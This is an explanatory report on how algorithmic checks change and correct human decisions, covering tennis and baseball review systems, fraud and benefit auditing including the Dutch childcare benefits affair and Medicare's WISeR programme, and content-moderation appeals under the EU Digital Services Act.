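Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in the paper now titled *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, which they last revised in November 2026. They combined Hawk-Eye's record of every bounce with the men's tour's record of challenges, because the score after a successful challenge no longer shows the umpires' original call. Their data cover 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, with 109 at seven tournaments without review and 589 at 28 tournaments with it. The researchers treat the officials in each match, up to ten people, as one decision-maker.

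Before players could appeal, umpires made the wrong call on 0.61% of bounces, or about four per match. The error rate was 13.9% for balls within 100 mm of a line and 32.9% for those within 20 mm. Once players could appeal, the error rate within 100 mm fell by 1.4 percentage points. After adjusting for differences such as distance from the line, ball speed and the stage of the tournament, the fall was 1.1 points, about 8% of the original rate, and no longer statistically significant.

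The types of mistake changed more clearly. The share of balls within 20 mm of a line that umpires called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%, although about 51% landed in during both periods. The published figures imply roughly these mistake rates:

| Where the ball landed | Wrong calls before review | Wrong calls with review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | 25% | 34% |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | 40% | 36% |

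Once a machine could overrule umpires, their mistakes increased most on close serves. The mistake rate on serves within 20 mm of a line rose by 7.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.9%, while the change on other close shots was not significant. Umpires know roughly where a serve will land and already watch that area closely, so they may have had little attention left to add. Between 20 and 100 mm from the line, where looking harder is more likely to help, umpires made fewer mistakes on both serves and other shots.

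These estimates are imprecise despite the 16,812 close bounces in the data, because review was introduced one tournament at a time and only seven tournaments came before it. When Almog and colleagues allow for this, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in mistakes on balls just outside the line runs from almost zero to 16 percentage points. The gap between that rise and the average change for balls up to 40 mm inside the line is 14.5 points (1.7 to 25.9). In the six events that the data cover both with and without review, the gap is only 10.2 points and is not statistically significant. The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

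Even so, players ended up with much better decisions. They challenged about 45% of the wrong "out" calls within 100 mm of a line and about 42% of the wrong "in" calls. Since Hawk-Eye reverses nearly every wrong call it reviews, the share of close calls that stayed wrong must have fallen from about 14% to about 7%. Most of that improvement came from Hawk-Eye's corrections, and very little from better umpiring. Daniel Martin, who co-wrote the study, makes the same distinction in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), where he calls the final decisions "way better".

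### The cost of being overruled

The February 2025 version of the paper, *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, uses a model of an umpire who dislikes public correction to explain why umpires would start to favour one kind of mistake. The paper no longer includes the model, but the reasoning is still useful.

A correct call is worth 1 to the umpire, and a mistake that nobody challenges is worth 0. A mistake that Hawk-Eye overturns is worth 1 + c, where c is the penalty for being overruled. If c is 0, the umpire cares only that the right result stands, and can relax because Hawk-Eye will fix some mistakes. If c is −1, the embarrassment of being overruled cancels the benefit of the corrected call. Below −1, an overturned mistake feels worse than an unchallenged one, so the umpire has a reason to concentrate harder.

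Concentration takes effort, so the umpire concentrates harder only while the expected benefit outweighs the extra effort. Even then, the umpire is often unsure where the ball landed and must still make a call. If both possible mistakes are equally unpleasant, the best call is the one that seems more likely to be right. If one mistake is worse, the umpire should sometimes make the less likely call to avoid it.

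In tennis, a wrong "out" call is worse than a wrong "in" call because it stops play. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the rally can't resume from where it ended. The umpire has to decide, in front of the crowd, whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either replay the point or award it. After a wrong "in" call, play continues, and a successful challenge gives the challenger the point.

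Almog and colleagues used calls made before review was introduced to estimate how much effort attention took, then used later calls to estimate the penalties. They estimated the penalty c as −1.37 for a wrong "out" call and −0.90 for a wrong "in" call. Because players challenged only 45% of wrong "out" calls, the average value of such a mistake was 0.45 × (1 − 1.37), or about −0.17. A wrong "out" call was therefore 1.17 worse than a correct call, compared with 1 before review. The same calculation for a wrong "in" call gives 0.96.

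With those values, an umpire who thinks the ball was in with probability p should call it in when 1.17p is greater than 0.96(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 45%. An umpire who thinks there is a 53% chance the ball was out would still call it in. This is a defensive decision, one that protects the person making it but somewhat reduces accuracy.

The estimates changed too much between versions of the paper to treat as measurements. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), an earlier version, reported in its abstract that umpires cared twice as much about wrong "out" calls under review. A year later the figure was 37% more, and a later version dropped the model. The evidence on attention is also mixed. Umpires did not get better at telling whether balls near the line were in or out, so on the closest calls review seems to have changed how willing they were to call a ball in, not how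 well they saw it.

Extra attention to some calls may also lead to more errors later in a match. *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field* (Heyes, Neidell and Sampat, 2021) found that baseball umpires put more effort into high-stakes calls, and that more effort on earlier calls increased errors on later ones.

### Did umpires become defensive, or did they learn?

A change in the matches themselves is unlikely to explain the shift. The share of balls landing close to a line hardly changed, and adjusting for serves, ball speed and the players involved reduces the 14.5-point gap only to 13.6. A senior official from the time told the researchers that the pool of umpires and their training had stayed the same, and that nobody had told them to call more balls in. The study has no good comparison group, because at clay-court tournaments, which did not use Hawk-Eye review, players could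 already ask the umpire to inspect the mark left by the ball.

Learning is a more serious rival explanation. Before review, umpires called too many close balls out. Earlier research on Wimbledon had found the same tendency, and experiments suggest it arises because people see a moving object as slightly further along its path than it is. Hawk-Eye showed umpires these mistakes, and an umpire who learned from them would call more balls in even without feeling any embarrassment. The shift also took more than a year to develop fully, which is consistent with gradual learning.

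Umpires' responses within matches support this too. Umpires shifted towards calling balls in by 11.5 percentage points more after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call than after it upheld one. After it overturned an "in" call, they shifted the other way by 6.7 points, although that result is less certain (p = 0.078). Both shifts are what we would expect if umpires were learning from their errors. If they feared embarrassment, we would expect a larger shift after wrong "out" calls, but the difference between the two shifts is not statistically significant.

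The result for close serves is hard to explain by learning alone, because correcting a bias should reduce the total number of mistakes, and on those serves the total rose. Umpires probably both learned and became defensive. An employer would want only the learning, and could try to get it by showing people their errors privately instead of reversing their decisions in public.

#### Doctors, judges and moderators

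Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply mainly where the reviewing algorithm is highly accurate. When unreliable software contradicts a doctor, the doctor can reasonably blame the software. Tennis corrections also appear on a stadium screen, while a red alert at Penda appears only on the clinician's computer. Defensiveness may still be one reason Penda's clinicians came to trigger fewer alerts.

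Like umpires, people in other jobs probably respond to which of their mistakes a check exposes. David Almog gave Kellogg Insight the example of a bail judge who might release fewer people if an algorithm could reverse a release. A moderator who faces review only after removing a post has an incentive to leave more posts up. The breast-screening safety net exposes missed cancers but never unnecessary recalls, so a defensive radiologist would recall more women. But recalls did not rise in the German study, perhaps because the alerts were private and not binding.

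An organisation that starts auditing decisions should therefore count each type of error separately.

### Wimbledon without line judges

Wimbledon went further in 2025 and replaced all 300 line judges with automatic calling. An article by Feng Li (2025), a professor of information management, reports that 80 former line judges stayed on as court assistants but could not make calls. Players had no formal way to challenge the system.

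In a fourth-round match, Sonay Kartal was serving at 4–4 in the first set when she hit a backhand long. Her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, should have won the game, according to The Spectator's *Does AI belong on the tennis court?* (2025). The system made no call, and the umpire ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova complained that "they stole the game from me."

According to Forvis Mazars' *From centre court to control room*, an operator had accidentally switched the system off, it missed three balls that landed out, and nobody noticed at first. *Fault or future*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tournament's organisers apologised and blamed human error.

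When line judges made the first call, switching off Hawk-Eye would only have stopped players from appealing, and a line judge would still have called Kartal's shot out. Under automatic calling, silence means the ball was in, so a system that is off looks the same as one that has judged every ball in. The umpire and the television audience could see the court, but nobody had the job of making the call when the machine did not.

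This one failure is a better reason to plan for outages than to bring back line judges, who made about four wrong calls per match before Hawk-Eye review. A warning light for the umpire and clear authority to call the lines during an outage would have dealt with this case, although umpires who rarely call lines may gradually get worse at it.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball kept its umpires when it introduced the Automated Ball-Strike system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call immediately, and the system's call is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

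In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) count 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games up to 24 August, or just over four per game. The system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. The Canadian Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026) gives a figure of 54% for the whole regular season. Batters then did better with their challenges in the playoffs, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

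The success rate of baseball challenges varies with who makes them. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, in figures from earlier in the season, shows that catchers won 59% of 2,296 challenges, batters 47% of 2,064 and pitchers 35% of 92. Catchers may do better because they have the best view.

Players challenge the calls that look doubtful, so a 54% overturn rate does not mean that umpires get half their calls wrong. Players also leave many mistakes unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, the batting side challenged only about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31% to 65%. Having one challenge left instead of two made little difference, so saving challenges for later explains only a small part of this. Players mostly seem unable to tell which calls the system would reverse.

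#### Did baseball umpires change their calls?

Baseball umpires called a smaller strike zone in 2026 than the trend since 2015 predicted. Among four-seam fastballs within three inches of the zone's edge, they called strikes on 25% of those outside the zone, compared with an average of 42% in earlier seasons. Their error rate on those inside the zone stayed at about 15%. As in tennis, the umpires mainly changed where they drew the line between the two calls. Their consistency in applying that line followed its earlier trend.

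The league also redefined the strike zone that season, which makes the change hard to interpret. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* puts the top and bottom of the new zone at 53.5% and 27% of the player's height, with the pitch measured as it crosses the middle of the plate. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, treats this as a new definition of a strike and warns that the new method alone may lower measured accuracy. Lee and colleagues measure every season against the same zone and adjust for the new definition, but all umpires received the new zone and the challenge system at the same time.

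The simpler explanation for the smaller zone seems to be that umpires were following the new definition. Defensive calling does not explain it very well. Catchers, who challenge called balls, won more challenges than batters, who challenge called strikes, so an umpire trying to avoid public corrections would have had some reason to call more strikes, not fewer. Baseball also lacks tennis's awkward mistake, because officials can usually correct either kind of wrong call by changing the count.

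After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Changing a strike to a ball had the opposite effect, but it was not statistically significant. Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game.

Umpires had tended to favour batters with several All-Star selections by calling a smaller strike zone for them. The gap between these batters and others also shrank considerably in the 2026 season.

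## Fraud and payment review: scoring claimants or auditing officials

Hawk-Eye shows a tennis umpire within seconds whether a challenged call was right. Officials who review benefit claims, medical bills or bank transactions may never learn whether they decided correctly, because a false claim that gets through looks the same as an honest one. An agency can therefore use a poor check for years without noticing its errors.

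People use "AI fraud review" for two different systems. In one, a model scores claimants or transactions and an investigator looks into those with high scores, so a human checks the AI. In the other, an official decides the case and a model looks for mistakes in the decision, so the AI checks a human.

### One claim, two systems

A hypothetical shop worker in the United States earns $800 every two weeks and applies for food assistance. Under the first system, a model compares her application with past ones and gives it a high score, perhaps because her hours vary and she has moved twice. An investigator holds the payment and asks for payslips and a letter from her employer. If the documents match her application, she gets her money weeks late, but if she misses the deadline for sending them, she may get nothing.

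Under the second system, a caseworker reads the claimant's payslips, enters a monthly income of $1,600 and approves the claim. The programme's rules multiply two-weekly pay by 2.15, because a month is slightly longer than four weeks, so the correct figure is $1,720. Before the first payment, a language model compares the payslips with the entry and flags the difference. The caseworker checks that one calculation and corrects the entry.

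When a system that scores claimants raises a false alarm, the claimant waits for weeks. A false alarm from a system that audits officials takes up a few minutes of the caseworker's time. But the auditing system would not find a job that the claimant had hidden, because the file contains no record of it. A scoring model with access to employers' wage records might find the job.

### Why most fraud flags are wrong

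Suppose 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 claims, 500 are fraudulent and the model flags 450 of them. It also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 honest claims. Only about 8% of its 5,425 flags are correct.

A more sensitive model would hardly help. Even if it caught every fraud, only 9% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the flags to be right.

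An investigator with this queue sees about 11 honest claimants for every fraudster. An investigator who cleared every case without reading it would be right 92% of the time, so alert fatigue can set in without any visible drop in accuracy.

Investigators under pressure to find fraud can make the opposite mistake. Suppose they confirm 80% of the real frauds in the queue and wrongly accuse 5% of the honest claimants. They would accuse 360 fraudsters and 249 honest people, so 41% of their accusations would be false. Their review would still do a lot of good by clearing 95% of the honest people the model flagged, but it would not make an accusation reliable.

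#### Do scores and explanations help analysts?

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested this with professional fraud analysts and real online-shopping transactions. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with a model's fraud score, or the data with the score and an explanation of it. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

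In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) then made the experiment more like the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations added anything. Scores may still be useful for choosing which transactions an analyst reviews. But the analyst could then judge each case with the score hidden, which is a form of blind review.

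### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A risk score influenced the work of Dutch investigators, who did not have the reasons behind it. The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later, so parents can end up owing money. From 2011, political pressure led the tax authority's benefits office to concentrate on fraud, and in 2013 the office introduced a model that estimated the risk that an application was incorrect.

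The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in 2020. Its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes how the model learned from correct and incorrect applications and scored each month's applications on dozens of indicators. Officials manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. Applications with low scores were approved automatically, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

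Officials could not see which indicators had produced a high score. They could hold back the payment, ask the parent for documents and then release some or all of the money, including any arrears. A person therefore decided these cases, but an official who doesn't know what looked suspicious has nothing specific to check and can't tell whether a document resolves the suspicion. Parents had the same problem, because the tax authority consistently refused to explain what it thought was wrong.

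One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Records show that the model used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), on a later parliamentary inquiry, lists dual nationality as a risk factor, but the data protection authority found that this model did not use it. Officials also searched for applicants by nationality themselves. In one case, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

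#### How much of the harm came from the model?

At 100 cases a month, the model would have selected about 7,000 applications in six years, while the affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. Much of the harm must therefore have come from the officials' own searches and the rules they applied. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature. If the authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and was reclaiming more than €3,000, it also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and those parents lost the right to repay in instalments.

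The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new detection methods. This requirement rewarded accusations whether or not they were right, and a better model would not have removed that incentive.

The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) calls the failings serious and systemic and finds that they involved all branches of government. Nobody has a firm count of the people wrongly accused. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not victims. That figure comes from internal documents and seven people close to the process.

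### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, has private companies use AI to review requests for certain procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. The programme, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in six states in January 2026, with one company for each state.

Under the *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a doctor sends in the patient's records before the procedure, and the company compares them with Medicare's coverage rules, normally within three days. The company can approve a request without a clinician's confirmation, but a clinician must review the request and agree before the company can refuse it for not meeting the rules.

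The doctor can then resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. They can also perform the procedure anyway and appeal when Medicare refuses the claim. Doctors who skip the advance request face a similar review before Medicare pays.

WISeR checks decisions in both directions, with the model reviewing a doctor's decision to treat and a clinician reviewing the case for refusing payment. The company's decision is final unless someone gets it reversed. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

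#### Who gains from a wrong refusal

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions, and earns nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or appeal overturns.

These rules discourage refusals that doctors are likely to fight. But a wrong refusal still pays if the doctor or patient gives up, and delays make that more likely. CMS also reduces payments for inaccurate or late decisions, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of these records.

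#### What the published figures show

EFF reports that the records show two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing letters or patterns of refusals. Hanson notes that the letters are not proof that patients lost necessary care. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

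In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved initially, and the rate rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physician review reversed about 58% of the initial refusals. If this was the compulsory review before a refusal was issued, it caught many of the model's mistakes, but if it came after doctors had complained, the compulsory review had missed them. Some refusals may also have been reversed because the doctor later supplied missing paperwork.

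Doctors have performed fewer of the procedures since the programme began. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, who compared the six states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the programme. This is good evidence that WISeR changed what doctors did, but it doesn't show whether the reviews were accurate, because correct refusals, wrong refusals and long delays would all reduce the number of procedures. The Office of Sen. Cantwell reports that approval of urgent requests at one Washington hospital system went from taking one day to taking between 15 and 20 days.

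Accuracy can't be judged unless CMS publishes how often independent clinicians disagree with the companies' approvals and refusals. In a letter released in June 2026, lawmakers complained that CMS had not yet published comprehensive data (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Approvals need particular attention because they may involve no human judgement. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

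### Auditing the officials' decisions

The base-rate arithmetic changes when a model checks decisions that people have already made. The table covers four kinds of decision, and in each the model again flags 90% of errors and 5% of correct decisions. The middle two rows use the 5,425 flagged claims from the fraud example, after investigators have cleared some claimants and accused others. The last row assumes that caseworkers get 10% of benefit calculations wrong.

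| What the model checks | Cases | Share wrong or fraudulent | Right flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims, for fraud | 100,000 | 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Claims that investigators cleared | 4,816 | 1.9% | 81 | 236 | 26% |
| Claims that investigators called fraudulent | 609 | 41% | 224 | 18 | 93% |
| Caseworkers' benefit calculations | 100,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

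Checking accusations is by far the most efficient use of the model here, because there are few of them, many are wrong, and a wrong one does serious harm. An agency that can run only one audit should probably start with the cases its officials decided against someone.

The table is optimistic in one respect. The first model had already flagged all 249 wrongly accused claimants, so a second model that used the same data would tend to repeat those mistakes. An auditor would need different evidence, such as the documents claimants sent in and the official's reasons.

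An auditing model would also need the right standard. A Dutch official who reclaimed a family's whole benefit over a missing signature may have applied the rules as the office then understood them, and a model that checked decisions against those rules would not have flagged the case. To catch it, the model would have to look for penalties out of proportion to the mistake, and someone would first have to decide that such penalties count as errors.

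#### What agencies and companies have reported

There is much less evidence on auditing officials than on scoring claimants. For American food assistance, the best published estimate of what AI review could do before payment is still Chohlas-Wood's simulation, whose detection rates are assumed. The simulation is a reasonable basis for a trial, but it cannot show how many of the flags tired caseworkers would accept, or how many new errors they would make by accepting false ones.

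Banks could use the same approach on money-laundering alerts. Monitoring software flags a transaction, an analyst closes the alert or reports it to the authorities, and compliance staff re-read a sample of the closed alerts. Software companies now offer models that re-read every closed alert. Insurers can have models re-read the claims their adjusters have settled to look for overpayments and missed signs of fraud.

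Almost all the published results for both uses appear to come from vendors. A vendor's count of extra problems found is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms and an independent check of the cases the model passed. A bank that wants to know whether such a tool works will have to test it on its own closed alerts.

### Errors in the cases nobody investigates

Like vendors, agencies lack this information. An agency learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates it, and it seldom investigates claims that an official or model has cleared. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem because the known outcomes, or labels, cover only the cases that earlier decisions selected for investigation.

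In the fraud example, the model misses 50 of the 500 fraudulent claims, leaving them among the 94,575 claims it did not flag. If the agency investigates only flagged claims, it will see the 450 frauds the model caught but won't be able to tell whether the model missed 50 or 5,000. An official's wrong approvals go undetected in the same way.

Wrong refusals are somewhat easier to detect because people can appeal, but appeals are selective too. The lawmakers' letter on WISeR cites a 2018 government report on private Medicare plans in which 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be far lower, though it could also be high if many patients with good cases never appealed.

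#### How a model learns from past suspicion

Selective labels can also distort a model's training. Suppose 5% of applications from each of two groups contain errors, and officials check 20% of applications from the first group but 5% from the second. They will record errors in 1% of all applications from the first group and 0.25% from the second. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct will score the first group as four times as risky. It will then send more of that group for checking, and the additional errors recorded will seem to confirm the score.

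The Dutch model was open to this problem because it was trained on earlier classifications of applications as correct or incorrect. Removing nationality from the indicators would not fully solve it, since other indicators can vary with nationality. Auditing models have the same weakness. A model trained on past corrections of caseworkers is trained to find the kinds of mistakes supervisors caught, and may miss others.

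### Random re-examination of cleared cases

The remedy is to investigate some cleared cases at random. The sample must include cases that neither the official nor the model questioned, because only those can reveal errors that both missed. An experienced reviewer then judges each case blind. The reviewer should also gather new evidence, for example by contacting an employer, or the review will miss whatever the original file lacked.

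The audit of default judgments described earlier worked on this principle. It found six seriously defective requests out of 92, a rate of 6.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 14%. A small sample can show that a problem exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of its size.

Fraud is harder to measure this way because it is so rare. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would probably contain no fraud. Finding none would suggest that at most about 0.3% of unflagged claims, or 284, were fraudulent, in which case the model would be catching at least 61% of frauds. To narrow the range much further, the agency would need to burden many thousands of honest people with investigations.

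An agency can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily among claims that scored just below the threshold. It has to record each claim's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, so that a fraud found where it checked one claim in five counts as five. It still needs to check some claims with very low scores, because a new kind of fraud that the model does not detect will score low.

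Officials' ordinary mistakes are common enough for random re-examination to work well. If caseworkers get 10% of decisions wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. In the American food assistance program, every state already re-examines randomly chosen cases regularly, including some in which it refused or stopped benefits. Using the cases that received benefits, the US Department of Agriculture estimated that payment errors, including both overpayments and underpayments, amounted to 10.93% of benefits in the 2024 fiscal year.

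A state could run an AI auditor silently on these sampled cases and compare its flags with what the reviewers found. This would measure s, the share of wrong decisions the model flags, and f, the share of right decisions it flags, at little extra cost and without delaying anyone's payment. Measuring how caseworkers respond to the flags would take a trial in which only some of them see the model's output.

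Whoever runs the sample must have no stake in the result. States review their own food assistance cases and can face financial penalties for high error rates. The US Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 after it found that many states had biased their reviews.

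## Content moderation: human appeals against machines and machine second opinions on moderators

Readers may disagree about whether a Facebook post is a threat or a joke, so a moderation error can be harder to prove than a caseworker's error about a claimant's monthly income, which an auditor can check against payslips. Social media companies make millions of moderation decisions a day, mostly by machine, and users can appeal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has also begun to use language models to check some decisions before they take effect.

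### From post to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a typical process. Software compares each post with material that Meta has already removed, and takes down exact or near copies. Programs called classifiers estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the software may leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a moderator. The software orders the moderators' queue, putting severe, fast-spreading and probable violations first. Moderators also see posts that users have reported.

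Facebook users can appeal the removal of their own post or a decision to leave up a post they reported. In the European Union (EU), users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube among the platforms it covers.

This is human-checks-AI, but people check only what the software sends them or what a user contests.

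### How much the machines decide

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on content moderation. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items of ordinary user content in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Nearly half of these removals were for spam. Excluding spam, the automated share was 66%, and it varied widely by subject. Software made 94% of the removals for adult nudity, but 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement, where the meaning usually depends on context.

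TikTok relies on automation even more. Its systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives a figure of 94.1% of about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026. TikTok's EU moderation staff meanwhile shrank from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

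Comparisons between platforms are less reliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 against the public database in which platforms must log each decision. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but logged no decisions as fully automated. X logged almost all of its decisions as manual and reported making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

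The platforms' accuracy figures are even easier to misread. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had 100% accuracy, 96% precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and 52% recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught). A system can miss nearly half of the violations and still round to 100% accuracy because almost all posts are harmless. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content. That recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from the other platforms, but a system that removed nothing could also be close to 99% accurate.

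### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed against 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). As with challenged calls in baseball, that rate covers only the decisions people contested, so it doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show how misleading a reversal rate can be.

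| Reason for removal | Items removed | Appeals per 100 removals | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 10.94 million | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0% |
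| All removals | 23.80 million | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of its removals for cybersecurity and for hateful conduct, yet the reversal rates on appeal were 94% and 12%. The whole difference comes from how many people appealed. Someone whose harmless link has vanished as a security threat has a strong case, while the few who really were spreading malicious links may not bother to appeal. People whose insults Facebook has removed appeal much more often, and usually lose. (The shares are approximate, because some appeals concern removals from before January.)

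The last column isn't an error rate either. It leaves out every wrong removal that the user accepted, and a restoration may mean only that a second reviewer judged the same post more leniently. Meta warns that some restored content wasn't removed by mistake, and that some mistakes don't lead to restoration.

Random samples give a better estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of the company's removals worldwide were mistaken. If that rate had applied to Facebook's EU removals in the first half of the year, about 2.4 million would have been wrong. Even if each of the 786,000 restorations corrected a mistake, appeals would have fixed only about a third of those mistakes.

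The same caution applies to differences between languages. Among Facebook posts that software had removed, the share later restored ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The classifiers may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may appeal more readily. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reviewing a sample of removals in each language, including those nobody contested.

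Independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Only unusually determined users take a case that far, so this rate applies to an even less typical group.

### What the law requires of an appeal

Article 20(6) of the Act requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This rule applies only to appeals, so a machine can lawfully remove a post with no human involvement, and the removal stands unless the user objects.

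"Supervision" is also a weaker word than "decision". A moderator who opens each post and makes up their own mind clearly satisfies the rule, but it is less clear whether one who approves a screenful of a model's recommendations does. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to resolve in the first half of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent looking at the post.

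Having people properly review complaints would take a modest number of staff. Facebook's three largest groups of complaints in the EU (over removed content, closed accounts and reported posts left up) totaled about 8 million in six months, or 44,000 a day. At one minute per complaint, 92 people working eight-hour shifts could handle them, and at five minutes, 460 could. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta had about 5,900 moderation staff for the EU in its latest figures, down from about 7,700 in March.

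But a second look helps only if the reviewer has something the first decision lacked. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal process did not let users explain themselves or add evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If a user can't explain that a phrase is a line from a song, the reviewer has only the same words that misled the classifier. If the reviewer also sees which rule the classifier applied, anchoring makes it even harder to judge the post afresh.

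### Meta's second opinion

Meta said in January 2025 that it had started using language models to give a second opinion on some content before taking action. Its later reports do not make clear whether this means AI is checking human decisions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) mention "multiple layers of review before removal" in some cases, but do not specify whether the first layer is a moderator or a classifier, or what happens when the layers disagree. If the first opinion comes from a classifier, the language model is checking another program rather than a human decision.

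The rule for disagreements matters as much as the model. Meta wanted fewer wrongful removals, so it may well remove a post only when both opinions favour removal. Suppose a first reviewer proposes 1,000 removals, of which 100 are wrong, and the model agrees with 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Facebook would remove 855 posts correctly and 40 wrongly. Precision would rise from 90% to 95.5%, but it doesn't count the 45 posts that broke the rules and would stay up. If the model often made the same mistakes as the first reviewer and agreed with 80% of the wrong removals, precision would reach only 91.4%, and the same 45 violations would stay up.

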